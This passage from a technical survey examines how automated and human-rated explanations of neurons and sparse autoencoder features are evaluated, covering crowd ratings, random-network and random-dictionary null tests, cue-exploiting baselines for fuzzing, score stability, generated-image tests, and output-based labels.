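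Workers also make mistakes, in about 23% of their answers. If one worker rated each of the 50,000 images for a concept present in 50 of them, there would be about 11,500 false yes answers and fewer than 40 true ones. The study therefore combines three ratings per image with Bayes' rule:

P(present | ratings) = π·P(ratings | present) / [π·P(ratings | present) + (1 − π)·P(ratings | absent)],

where π is the probability that the concept is present before anyone has rated the image. If π is 5% and two of three workers answer yes, the result is only 15%, whereas a majority vote would count the concept as present. If SigLIP's estimate puts π at 50%, the same three answers give 77%.

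These techniques cut the cost about 40-fold, to $2.16 per pair. The study covered 100 units in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of a vision transformer, with labels from five methods. Linear Explanations performed best. It can describe a unit as a weighted sum such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat, although here it had to use a single concept. It is the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations. Methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this to their labels, which fit only the strongest activations and vary more in quality.

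The best correlations were only about 0.2, which means that the label accounts for about 4% of the variance in the unit's activation. Errors by the workers lower the scores somewhat, and a yes-or-no concept can never fully match activations that vary by degree.

SigLIP's role in the study could also favour Linear Explanations, which uses SigLIP to choose its labels. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study with two raters per image, also reports results with the same π for every image, which makes it possible to check for this bias. The averages for each method, first with SigLIP's estimates of π and then with the uniform π, were as follows.

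| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.21, 0.18 | 0.24, 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.18, 0.15 | 0.19, 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.17, 0.16 | 0.09, 0.07 |

Linear Explanations still leads without SigLIP's estimates, but by margins not much larger than the statistical uncertainty. Describe-and-Dissect no longer has the clear lead over CLIP-Dissect that it had when raters saw only top images. Both versions of the study cover only late layers. Non-expert workers may also favour simple labels over ones that require specialist knowledge.

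### Predicting activations without words

People can also show whether they understand a unit by predicting its activations without a label. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed crowd workers nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then asked which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The experiment covered 767 units in nine networks, with 30 people per unit and more than 130,000 responses.

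The workers were right about 80% of the time when the reference images were real photographs and the new images came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. Reference images generated by an algorithm to activate the unit as strongly as possible were less helpful in every network tested.

Accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues made the choice slightly harder. For two networks, they kept the same reference photographs but drew the more activating test image from around the unit's 99th percentile instead of its maximum. Accuracy dropped again at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that people found easiest with the most extreme images were not reliably easy with the less extreme ones. The drop does not seem to come from a second, unrelated kind of image lower in the range, since the activations tapered off smoothly from a single peak. A label-writing model given only the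 top images has the same limited evidence as these workers.

Zimmermann and colleagues found that larger networks were no easier to understand, and neither were networks trained on more data. They had hoped that larger networks would be easier, because a network with more units might not need to pack several concepts into each one. ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, the newest designs in the comparison, did worse than GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1). These results suggest that extra units alone won't make individual units clear, though they don't refute superposition.

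The share of correct choices is close to an AUC, since both measure how often someone ranks an active input above an inactive one. A worker can therefore score high even with too broad a concept in mind. For example, a worker who thought the pets unit responded to all animals would still choose a dog over a teapot.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running such an experiment on GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) replaces the human raters with a measure of image similarity, which picks the new image that is most like one of the unit's top images. This makes it possible to test arbitrary directions as well as neurons, but the result depends on how well the measure approximates human judgement.

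### Planted answers

Researchers can also test a labelling method on functions whose behaviour they already know. *FIND* (2023) is a benchmark of this kind for systems that describe black-box functions in text. When a method finds few clear concepts in a real network, either the network or the method could be at fault, and testing on known functions removes this ambiguity. But unlike a designed function, a hidden unit may have no short description.

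In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to make pairs of realistic pictures with one known difference. In synCUB, a bird's breast might change from solid to spotted while the bird, its pose and the background stay the same. In synCOCO, the edit removes one type of object, such as umbrellas, from a busy scene. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

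Before using the pairs, they matched sparse autoencoder features to concepts that people had marked in ordinary photographs. A concept may be split among several features, so they allowed up to three per concept. The procedure picks the feature that best fits the concept, removes the images it covers, and looks for another feature that fits the rest. It stops when F1 no longer improves. If six images show a striped belly and a feature is active on three of them and nowhere else, F1 is 0.67. Adding a second feature that is active on two more of the six, and on no other images, raises F1 to 0.91.

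The image pairs then show whether the matched features respond to the concept itself. A group of features counts as on if at least one of its members is active. For each pair, Klotz and colleagues calculate

(change in the group for the added attribute) − (change in the group for the removed attribute),

and average the results. When a solid breast becomes spotted, the "spotted" group should turn on, a change of +1, and the "solid" group should turn off, a change of −1. The pair then scores 2. If "solid" stays on, it scores 1. In synCOCO nothing is added, so the highest possible score is 1.

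A better match on ordinary photographs did not always mean a stronger response to the edits. For TopK autoencoders on the bird images, the match improved up to a dictionary size of 2,048, while the response peaked at a small size and then fell steeply. On the busy scenes, the response declined in the largest dictionaries for three of the four types of autoencoder, even where the match held steady or kept improving. Across all the dictionaries, the two scores rose together on birds, but on scenes they were almost unrelated when several features could share a concept. A larger dictionary has more features that happen to appear alongside a concept in the photographs, which may be why some of them fail to respond when only that concept changes.

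Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Theirs had between 128 and 4,096 entries and described whole images, so the best size could be quite different for language models, whose dictionaries can have millions of entries. The test counts any activation above zero as on, so it ignores differences in strength. It can only cover concepts that people have annotated, so it misses anything else the autoencoder found.

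### How many images a label needs

Even a good metric can choose the wrong label by chance if the probing dataset is small and the list of candidates is long. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) bound this error by treating labelling as machine learning in reverse. Labelling searches for a concept that fits a unit, much as training searches for a network that fits human labels, so the same statistical theory applies.

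Suppose there are m candidate labels and the images are an independent random sample of those that matter. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's measured score is then within

r = √[ln(2m/δ) / (2n)]

of its true score. The candidate with the highest measured score can therefore be at most 2r worse than the best one. For accuracy, n is the size of the probing dataset. With 1,000 candidates, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.01. For IoU, only images that activate the unit or contain the concept count towards n. If there are 100 of them, r is 0.23, and the chosen label could in the worst case be 0.46 below the best.

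Accuracy has the tightest guarantee, but it fails both the missing-labels and the extra-labels test. Most inputs neither activate the unit nor contain the concept, so accuracy is easy to estimate precisely but tells us little about the label. Collecting more images of the rare concept gives a more precise estimate of a metric such as IoU. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, the error shrank with the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes about four times as many.

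They also propose giving each unit a set of possible labels. The method draws a new dataset of the same size from the old one, with repeats allowed, and labels the unit again. After 100 rounds, it adds labels to the set, most frequent first, until they account for at least 95 rounds. On ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels were more stable and concrete than CLIP-Dissect's, which included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

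Yan and colleagues derive a minimum probability that the set contains the right label, but it holds only if that label is among the candidates and its true score exceeds all the others by a fixed margin. Nobody can check either condition for a hidden unit whose function is unknown. The proof also assumes that the rounds are independent, although they all reuse one dataset. Resampling cannot separate concepts that nearly always appear together in that dataset, so "zebra" could still score highest in all 100 rounds for a unit that detects stripes.

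## Tests in which a good score should be impossible

The missing-labels and extra-labels tests make a label worse and check that its score falls. A null test instead removes what the score is meant to measure, such as the network's training or the explanation, and computes the score again. If the score stays high, it was never evidence of the thing removed, though that thing may still have been present originally. A null test also needs a condition in which the score does drop sharply, because otherwise the score might be one that nothing can lower.

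### Networks that have learned nothing

An obvious test is to remove the model's training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the residual streams of Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions.

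| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Step 0 | all parameters, as they stood before training began |
| Re-randomised | all parameters, drawn afresh with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | all parameters except those that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions |
| Control | no parameters, but each token gets a new random starting vector every time it occurs |

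Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 sampled features from each SAE and judged them, mainly by fuzzing, in which the judge decides whether marked tokens fit an explanation. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The results were similar for detection and for measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations. But the random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, which fits an earlier result from Anthropic, where explanation scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

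Even a random network can have features that respond to a particular word. One feature in layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or Asics shoes. Another was active on "papers", including abrasive papers and the papers a driver carries. An untrained network still gives a token the same starting vector each time, and enough of that vector survives the random layers for an SAE to pick the token out. The explainer can then name the word and the judge can spot it. In the control, nothing links a word to its activations, so the explanations fail.

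These labels may still be accurate. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs may be faithfully describing the simple way a random network passes on the structure of its input. But then a good score is not evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned.

The trained and random networks did differ on another measure, which captures how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples, the entropy is

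H = −Σₜ pₜ · log pₜ.

A feature active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one active equally on four words has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

The control had high entropy in every layer, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is meaningful. Entropy is more informative when combined with the explanation score. Features in the random networks that were active on many different tokens tended to have poor explanation scores, while some features in the trained model had both high entropy and a high score, meaning that they responded to varied words that a single explanation could still cover. Even the combination is a rough guide to abstractness, because a feature for one word in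 several spellings is also active on several tokens.

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why SAEs work so well on random networks. The first is that text is already in superposition when it enters the network, and random layers preserve this. Suppose the input is x = Dz + noise, where z is a long list of properties, mostly zero, and D holds a direction for each. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

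Wx = (WD)z + W · noise,

which is again a sum of a few directions plus noise. The directions have changed, but the sparse list z has not.

The second hypothesis is that random layers add sparse structure of their own. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues passed both superposed data and plain Gaussian noise through a small random network. Before this step, an SAE needed far less activity to rebuild the superposed data than the noise, but afterwards the difference was much smaller. Passing pre-trained word vectors through such a network also made them easier to rebuild sparsely. The experiments make both hypotheses plausible, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in a real transformer.

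The result may depend on language. In earlier work on models of board games, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that rare words tend to correspond to particular meanings, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare.

### Dictionaries with random directions

Another test keeps the trained network but limits what the dictionary can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in three ways. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values, fixed the encoder's weights, or let each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point was at least 0.8, a version they call soft-frozen.

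The table shows results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best feature for a concept such as sentiment. For the editing score, the researchers transfer some feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The score is high if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

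| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder soft-frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the headline results, explanations scored 0.87 on a detection test for the restricted dictionaries and 0.90 for full training. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted dictionaries match the trained ones. This slightly overstates the match, because the headline figures use the best restricted dictionary for each measure. In tests across three layers of two models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

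The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point d has the form

v = 0.8d + 0.6u,

where u can be any direction at right angles to d. Training can therefore give an entry a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction. Two random directions in this layer of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so that is a lot of room for learning. Tightening the limit to 0.95 cuts the free part from 0.6 to about 0.31. The probing score then fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so the room to move does not explain most of the performance.

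The fixed encoder is the more informative case for judging explanations, because an explanation describes when a feature is active. This depends on the encoder, which can learn freely in the other two versions. With the encoder fixed at random, only about 30% of features had explanations that scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. So training the encoder does matter to the score. But 30% is still a lot of readable features to get from random projections, and someone who looked only at the best examples would find many of them.

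Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most common, while TopK recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. On Gemma, however, restricted versions of TopK came as close to fully trained ones as restricted versions of the other types did. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

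### Scoring without the explanation

The most direct null test removes the explanation. Chen did this with fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of an SAE on GPT-2 small. In each stored run, a language model had judged 20 snippets that activate the feature and five that don't.

In each activating snippet, the software that built these items marked the tokens with at least 30% of the snippet's highest activation. In each of the other snippets, it marked tokens at random positions. The number of marks was the average number of active tokens in an activating snippet, including weakly active ones, rounded up. Here is a made-up pair for a feature explained as "footwear", assuming that the activating snippets have three active tokens on average.

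| Snippet | Activations | Marked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| She bought new running shoes | 0, 0, 1, 2, 10 | shoes |
| The council met on Monday | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | The, met, on |

The judge is supposed to notice that "shoes" fits "footwear" and that "The", "met" and "on" don't. But anyone who knows that the wrong items have three marks can get both items right by counting the marks. In a real run, for feature 24047, every activating snippet had one mark and every other snippet had two, so counting gets all 25 items right. Over 1,001 runs, the counting rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

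The rule has some help because Chen supplies the number of marks that the wrong items carry. A version that works out this number from the unlabelled marks in a run scored 0.905. Chen devised that version after seeing the data, so Chen then tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of 27 runs for Gemma, its lead was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

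Other scores have similar weaknesses. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 snippets around the strongest activation, so 91.3% of the activating ones peak on the middle token. Predicting activity only on the middle token gives a simulation score of 0.73. OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five most activating excerpts first. Predicting activity throughout those five and none in the rest scores 0.227, while GPT-4, using the explanations, scored 0.160 on the same 400 neurons. GPT-4 was not given the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used it.

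Chen's evidence suggests that the judges mostly don't exploit the cues in fuzzing. When Chen gave the wrong items marks copied from the activating ones, the counting rule fell to chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used position, since it accepted activating snippets with an unmarked middle token 24 percentage points less often than others, though those snippets may also be harder. Even if the judges reached their 0.838 some other way, the counting rule shows that a score of that size on those items is possible without an explanation, so the score isn't enough to certify one.

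Chen also built a fairer test. For 49 of the features, it used 64-token windows of ordinary web text, cut so that the peak could fall anywhere, plus random windows. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among preset answers. Its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 with the right explanations and at 0.013 with shuffled ones. For the open model Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. The explanations therefore contain information about the features that a suitable test can detect.

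Chen also does not show that published rankings are wrong. Jev's scores were higher on the stored snippets than on the new windows, but both sets of scores ranked the features in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Most of the difference in scores seems to come from the length of the text, not from where the peak falls. The similar order is only weak reassurance, because nobody yet knows how large a distortion in the ranking the test would detect. When Chen planted an artificial position cue in the data to check this, the scores rose but the order of the features barely changed.

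### One neuron, several stories

Changing the data is another way to take away what an explanation relies on. If a neuron stands for song titles, it should still do so when the text comes from a different source. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reported a well-known failure of this kind. BERT is a 2018 language model that turns sentences into vectors of 768 numbers, and the paper treated each number in the last layer as a neuron.

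Among Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active for those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and mostly began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set alone would have supported a confident label. Across four collections of text, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

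In a null test by Bolukbasi and colleagues, pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were the top sentences for a direction or a random selection. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the random selections. The similar rates for neurons and random directions are not very surprising, because the axes of a residual stream have no special status. But finding a theme in the top examples cannot be evidence that a direction means anything if annotators find one for four out of five random directions.

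They trace the illusion partly to geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often close neighbours with a topic in common. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the space, so each has a different group of neighbours at the far end. The annotators contributed too, since some found patterns much more readily than others. But some patterns were real, with the frequency of certain words rising or falling steadily along some neurons in all four collections.

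The change in data can be much smaller than a switch from Quora to novels. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added slight random noise to the images of a probing dataset and found that this changed the concept assigned to up to 28% of the units in the deeper layers of an image classifier. A method that keeps only the best-scoring label can switch to the runner-up after a tiny change in the scores, so some of the new labels may be nearly as good as the old ones, but a reader can't tell this from the winning label alone.

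### Same average, different winners

Scores also depend on choices unrelated to the unit. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues varied four of them: the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanations, and the wording of an explanation, with its meaning unchanged. In most conditions, they used about 250 features from SAEs on Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B.

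Their main measure is the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features),

where the variance within features comes from scoring the same feature under different conditions. Suppose two features score 0.9 and 0.5 on one draw of examples. If they score 0.9 and 0.5 again on the next, all the variance is between features and the ICC is 1. If they trade places, the average is still 0.7, but the first draw gave no clue about which feature has the better explanation. Estimates can even dip below zero. The table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

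| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

By the usual standard, anything below 0.5 is poor. Simulation and detection hold up when the wording changes, but not when new examples are drawn from the same text. Fuzzing is poor throughout, even when only the wording changes. For simulation and detection, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, or less. The average scores hardly changed, though. Mean detection scores on Pythia, for example, stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text.

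Some of this instability may be harmless, since a feature for programming terms ought to score differently on Wikipedia than on code. But rankings also failed to carry over between the Pile and C4, two general collections where such specialisation should matter less. The ICC also falls when all features are about equally easy to explain, because there is then little variance between them. In that case, the ranking would be mostly noise even if the scores were fairly precise. Either way, a researcher who picks the ten best-explained features for closer study is choosing partly by chance.

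The same problem affects comparisons between types of SAE, which many papers use these scores to make. On Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. All these results come from one judge model and one layer per network. They also show only whether a score repeats, not whether it is right. As Chen points out, a cue present under every setting adds no variation, so an experiment like this cannot reveal it.

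### What a score needs beside it

Readers first need the score that the same pipeline gives a randomised network or a dictionary with random parts. The evidence for a claim that the features reflect what the network learned is the gap between that score and the reported one. If the gap is small, the entropy of the features can still show whether the trained network has well-explained features that go beyond single words.

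Chen proposes a similar rule for explanations. A score counts as evidence only if it beats the best rule that ignores the explanation, on the same items, and a shuffled explanation does not. The stored fuzzing scores for GPT-2 fail this test, because they reach 0.838 and the rule that ignores the explanation reaches 0.969. Jev's result on ordinary text beats rules based on position, since the best single position scored only 0.015, even when chosen afterwards. A tougher baseline, given each window's true average activation but nothing about individual tokens, scored 0.166. Jev's lead over it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. An even better approach is to remove the cues when building the items, by cutting windows at random offsets and giving right and wrong items the same pattern of marks.

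Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation on a new draw of examples as the default check, since it takes few resources. They suggest treating a comparison with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. They also ask researchers to name the text collection and the explainer's version, and to state how they selected the examples and how many draws they made. Checking whether two explanations are similar cannot replace repeating the evaluation, because explanations stayed similar even when their scores did not. The resampling method of Yan and colleagues serves the same purpose for a single label, but it reuses one dataset, so it would not have exposed the problem with neuron 221. Exposing it requires text from a different source, as Bolukbasi and colleagues advised.

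Random baselines take more compute, because each needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each.

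## Experiments on inputs and on units

A label can beat a random baseline and still name something that only accompanies the unit's real trigger, because the label is based on whatever inputs the dataset happened to contain. In an experiment, researchers deliberately change one thing. They can make new inputs from the label and check whether the unit responds, or change the unit's activation and measure the effect on the model's output.

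### Pictures made from a label

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test the labels of vision units with an image generator. They use the label as a prompt, run the generated pictures through the network and compare the unit's activations with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. They use two scores:

AUC = share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the photograph,

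MAD = (mean activation on generated pictures − mean on photographs) / standard deviation on photographs.

An AUC of 0.5 means that the label makes no difference. MAD has no upper limit and shows how much stronger the response is.

The test works only if a network responds to generated pictures much as it does to photographs. Kopf and colleagues checked this on 50 last-layer units in each of four classifiers. Generated pictures of the right category activated the units slightly more than photographs did, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. The correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random names.

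They then scored labels for hidden units near the end of six networks. CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged between 0.78 and 0.95, depending on the network, while MILAN's averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, which is close to guessing. INVERT's averaged between 0.73 and 0.96, but this test suits INVERT because it chooses labels by maximising AUC on labelled photographs. The test may also have understated the quality of MILAN's labels. Some of them, such as "white areas" and "nothing", are hard for an image generator to draw, so a low score could come from a bad label or a bad picture. Scores were generally lower in early layers, where units tend to respond to simple patterns that are hard to put into words.

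*LINE* (2026), a newer labelling method, uses CoSy for evaluation. It also generates pictures while searching for a label, so its search resembles CoSy's test.

### Why narrow labels do well

Like other scores based on generated inputs, CoSy's seldom penalise a label that is too narrow. Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs and cats, and 5% of the control photographs show one. Pictures generated from "dog" will activate the unit more than the 95% of photographs without a dog or cat do, and more than about half of the rest, for an AUC of 0.975. Pictures generated from the correct label, "pet", get the same score if they all show dogs or cats. If only half the pictures generated from "animal" do, that label scores about 0.73. The test gives the broad label a lower score but can't distinguish the narrow label from the correct one. If the unit responds slightly more to dogs than to cats,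 "dog" will score higher than "pet".

The unit is active on the photographs of cats in the control set, which is evidence against "dog". But the test doesn't take into account what the control photographs show, so they lower every label's score equally. In the missing-labels test by Oikarinen and colleagues, this form of AUC fell for only 53% of units and MAD for 60%, while both fell for over 99% in the extra-labels test. As one remedy, they suggest having a model judge whether the concept is present in each picture, including the control photographs.

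### An audit of GPT-4's explanations

In 2023, Huang and colleagues ran experiments on both inputs and units to check OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They drew 300 explanations at random from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. If the explanation was right, all of these sentences should activate the neuron. To find activity the explanation missed, the researchers also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether they fit the explanation. In a manual check, over 95% of the test sentences were valid, and the researchers removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

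Average precision was 0.64, so a neuron was active on about two-thirds of the items that fit its explanation. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the items that activated a neuron fit its explanation. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence, but not on "Thursday".

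So the explanations were informative but too unreliable to use as a basis for further work. Within this group, the simulation score had a correlation of only −0.1 with F1, though the simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes a correlation hard to detect. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero as active.

Some of the errors come from vague wording. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". An explanation such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza, and readers cannot ask for clarification. Huang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to write explanations in a programming language.

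### Swapping activations between sentences

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect what the model does with a concept. They ran the model on two prompts, such as "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is", and copied the activations of selected neurons from the first run into the second. If those neurons encode the year, the model's answer to the second prompt should change from 2024 to 2001. The score for this test, called an interchange intervention, is the share of prompt pairs in which the answer changes as predicted.

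The tasks, such as converting miles and naming a country's capital, involved numbers, verbs, times and places. These concepts appear in about 80,000 of the explanations. For each task, the researchers ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's explanations tied them to the concept, then swapped a growing share of them, starting from the top. This worked no better than swapping random neurons, except in the tasks involving numbers.

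The swaps succeeded far more often when the researchers instead picked neurons that were highly active on the concept's tokens and not on others. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. This ranking had the advantage of using the test prompts themselves, but it shows that the explanations had missed neurons that mattered.

The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. If hundreds of neurons together represent a year, any one of them could have a correct label even though changing it alone doesn't change the answer.

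The audit covers one model from 2019 and explanations written in 2023 from inputs alone. Researchers have since moved to newer models, better explainers and, often, sparse autoencoder features. The most direct response to the causal results was to write explanations starting from the output.

### Labels from the output

Setting a unit's activation to zero shows what the network loses without it, as when Hernandez and colleagues deleted units that MILAN had labeled as responding to text. Steering shows what happens when the activation is increased. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses such effects to write labels.

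Their cheapest method, VocabProj, doesn't run the model on any text. A language model's last step multiplies the residual stream by a matrix U, the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability of being the next token. The same matrix can be applied to the direction v that a feature adds to the residual stream:

w = U · LayerNorm(v),

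where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling before this step. The list w has one number per token. GPT-4o mini receives the 50 tokens with the highest numbers and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a label. The calculation ignores whatever later layers do with the direction, which probably explains why it works worse for features in early layers.

TokenChange includes those later layers. It runs 32 short random texts through the model twice, once normally and once with the feature fixed at a high activation, and averages the change in each token's logit. The explainer then receives the tokens whose logits changed most.

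Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with labels based on activating texts in two tests. For the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passes if the first five activate the feature more on average than the other five. For the output test, the researchers steer the model with the feature and, separately, with two random features. A judge reads the three sets of texts and picks the set that fits the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

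Labels from activating texts passed the output test 49.2% of the time for residual stream features in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj labels and 54.9% for TokenChange labels. The table shows results for MLP features in Llama-3.1-8B, with margins of error of up to three points.

| Label based on | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| VocabProj | 20.2% | 48.2% |
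| TokenChange | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| All three, with the raw data in one prompt | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| All three, with the finished labels joined | 39.1% | 55.5% |

Here the labels from outputs do little or no better on the output test and far worse on the input test. The evidence for combining the methods is stronger. Giving the explainer all the raw data worked better on both tests than giving it only the activating texts, although the gain on the output test is within the margin of error.

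Labeling from outputs also takes less computation than collecting activating texts. For all the MLP features in Gemma-2-2B, VocabProj takes about 140 times less and TokenChange about 390 times less. The labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature. The researchers took 1,850 "dead" features, which had never been active on the texts in Neuronpedia, and built prompts from the tokens and labels that the two methods produced. These prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features and 9% of the MLP features. But 73% of the successes came from prompts with only a start-of-text marker and one other token, which are not much like ordinary text.

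### Two true descriptions of one feature

One language model feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. The labels "business competition" and "war" can both be correct, because the first describes the inputs that activate the feature and the second describes the effect of amplifying it.

Suppose the model has read "The two retailers began a price", with logits of 1 for "war" and 2 each for "cut" and "list". If these are the only options, "war" has a probability of

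e¹ / (e¹ + e² + e²) = 0.16.

The sentence is about business competition, so the feature is active, say at 4. If each unit of activation adds 0.75 to the logit of "war" and nothing to the others, that logit rises to 4 and the probability of "war" rises to 0.79. These numbers are invented, but they show how the description of when the feature is active fits with the description of what it then does. Together, the two describe a feature that promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

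Either label alone would mislead someone. Someone who looked for the feature using texts about Napoleon might find no activity, and someone who amplified it to get more text about business would get text about battles instead.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the input and output descriptions of 100 Gemma features, including only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, as with business and war, and in another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description. In the remaining 13%, the two had no clear connection.

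### Roles written in the weights

In work that first appeared in January 2026, Liu and Deng identify roles from the weights alone, without example texts or an explainer. They compare a sparse autoencoder feature's encoder weights with the model's input token vectors to find which words tend to switch the feature on. They also compare its dictionary direction with the unembedding, as in VocabProj, to find which words it promotes.

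They call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models qualify as semantic by their output scores. That share depends heavily on the cut-offs, and in the 9B model it ranges from about half with loose cut-offs to a tenth with strict ones. The pattern across layers is more stable. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early features match input words and almost none promote particular output words, while over half of those in the last layer promote particular output words. A method based only on outputs would therefore miss what the early features do.

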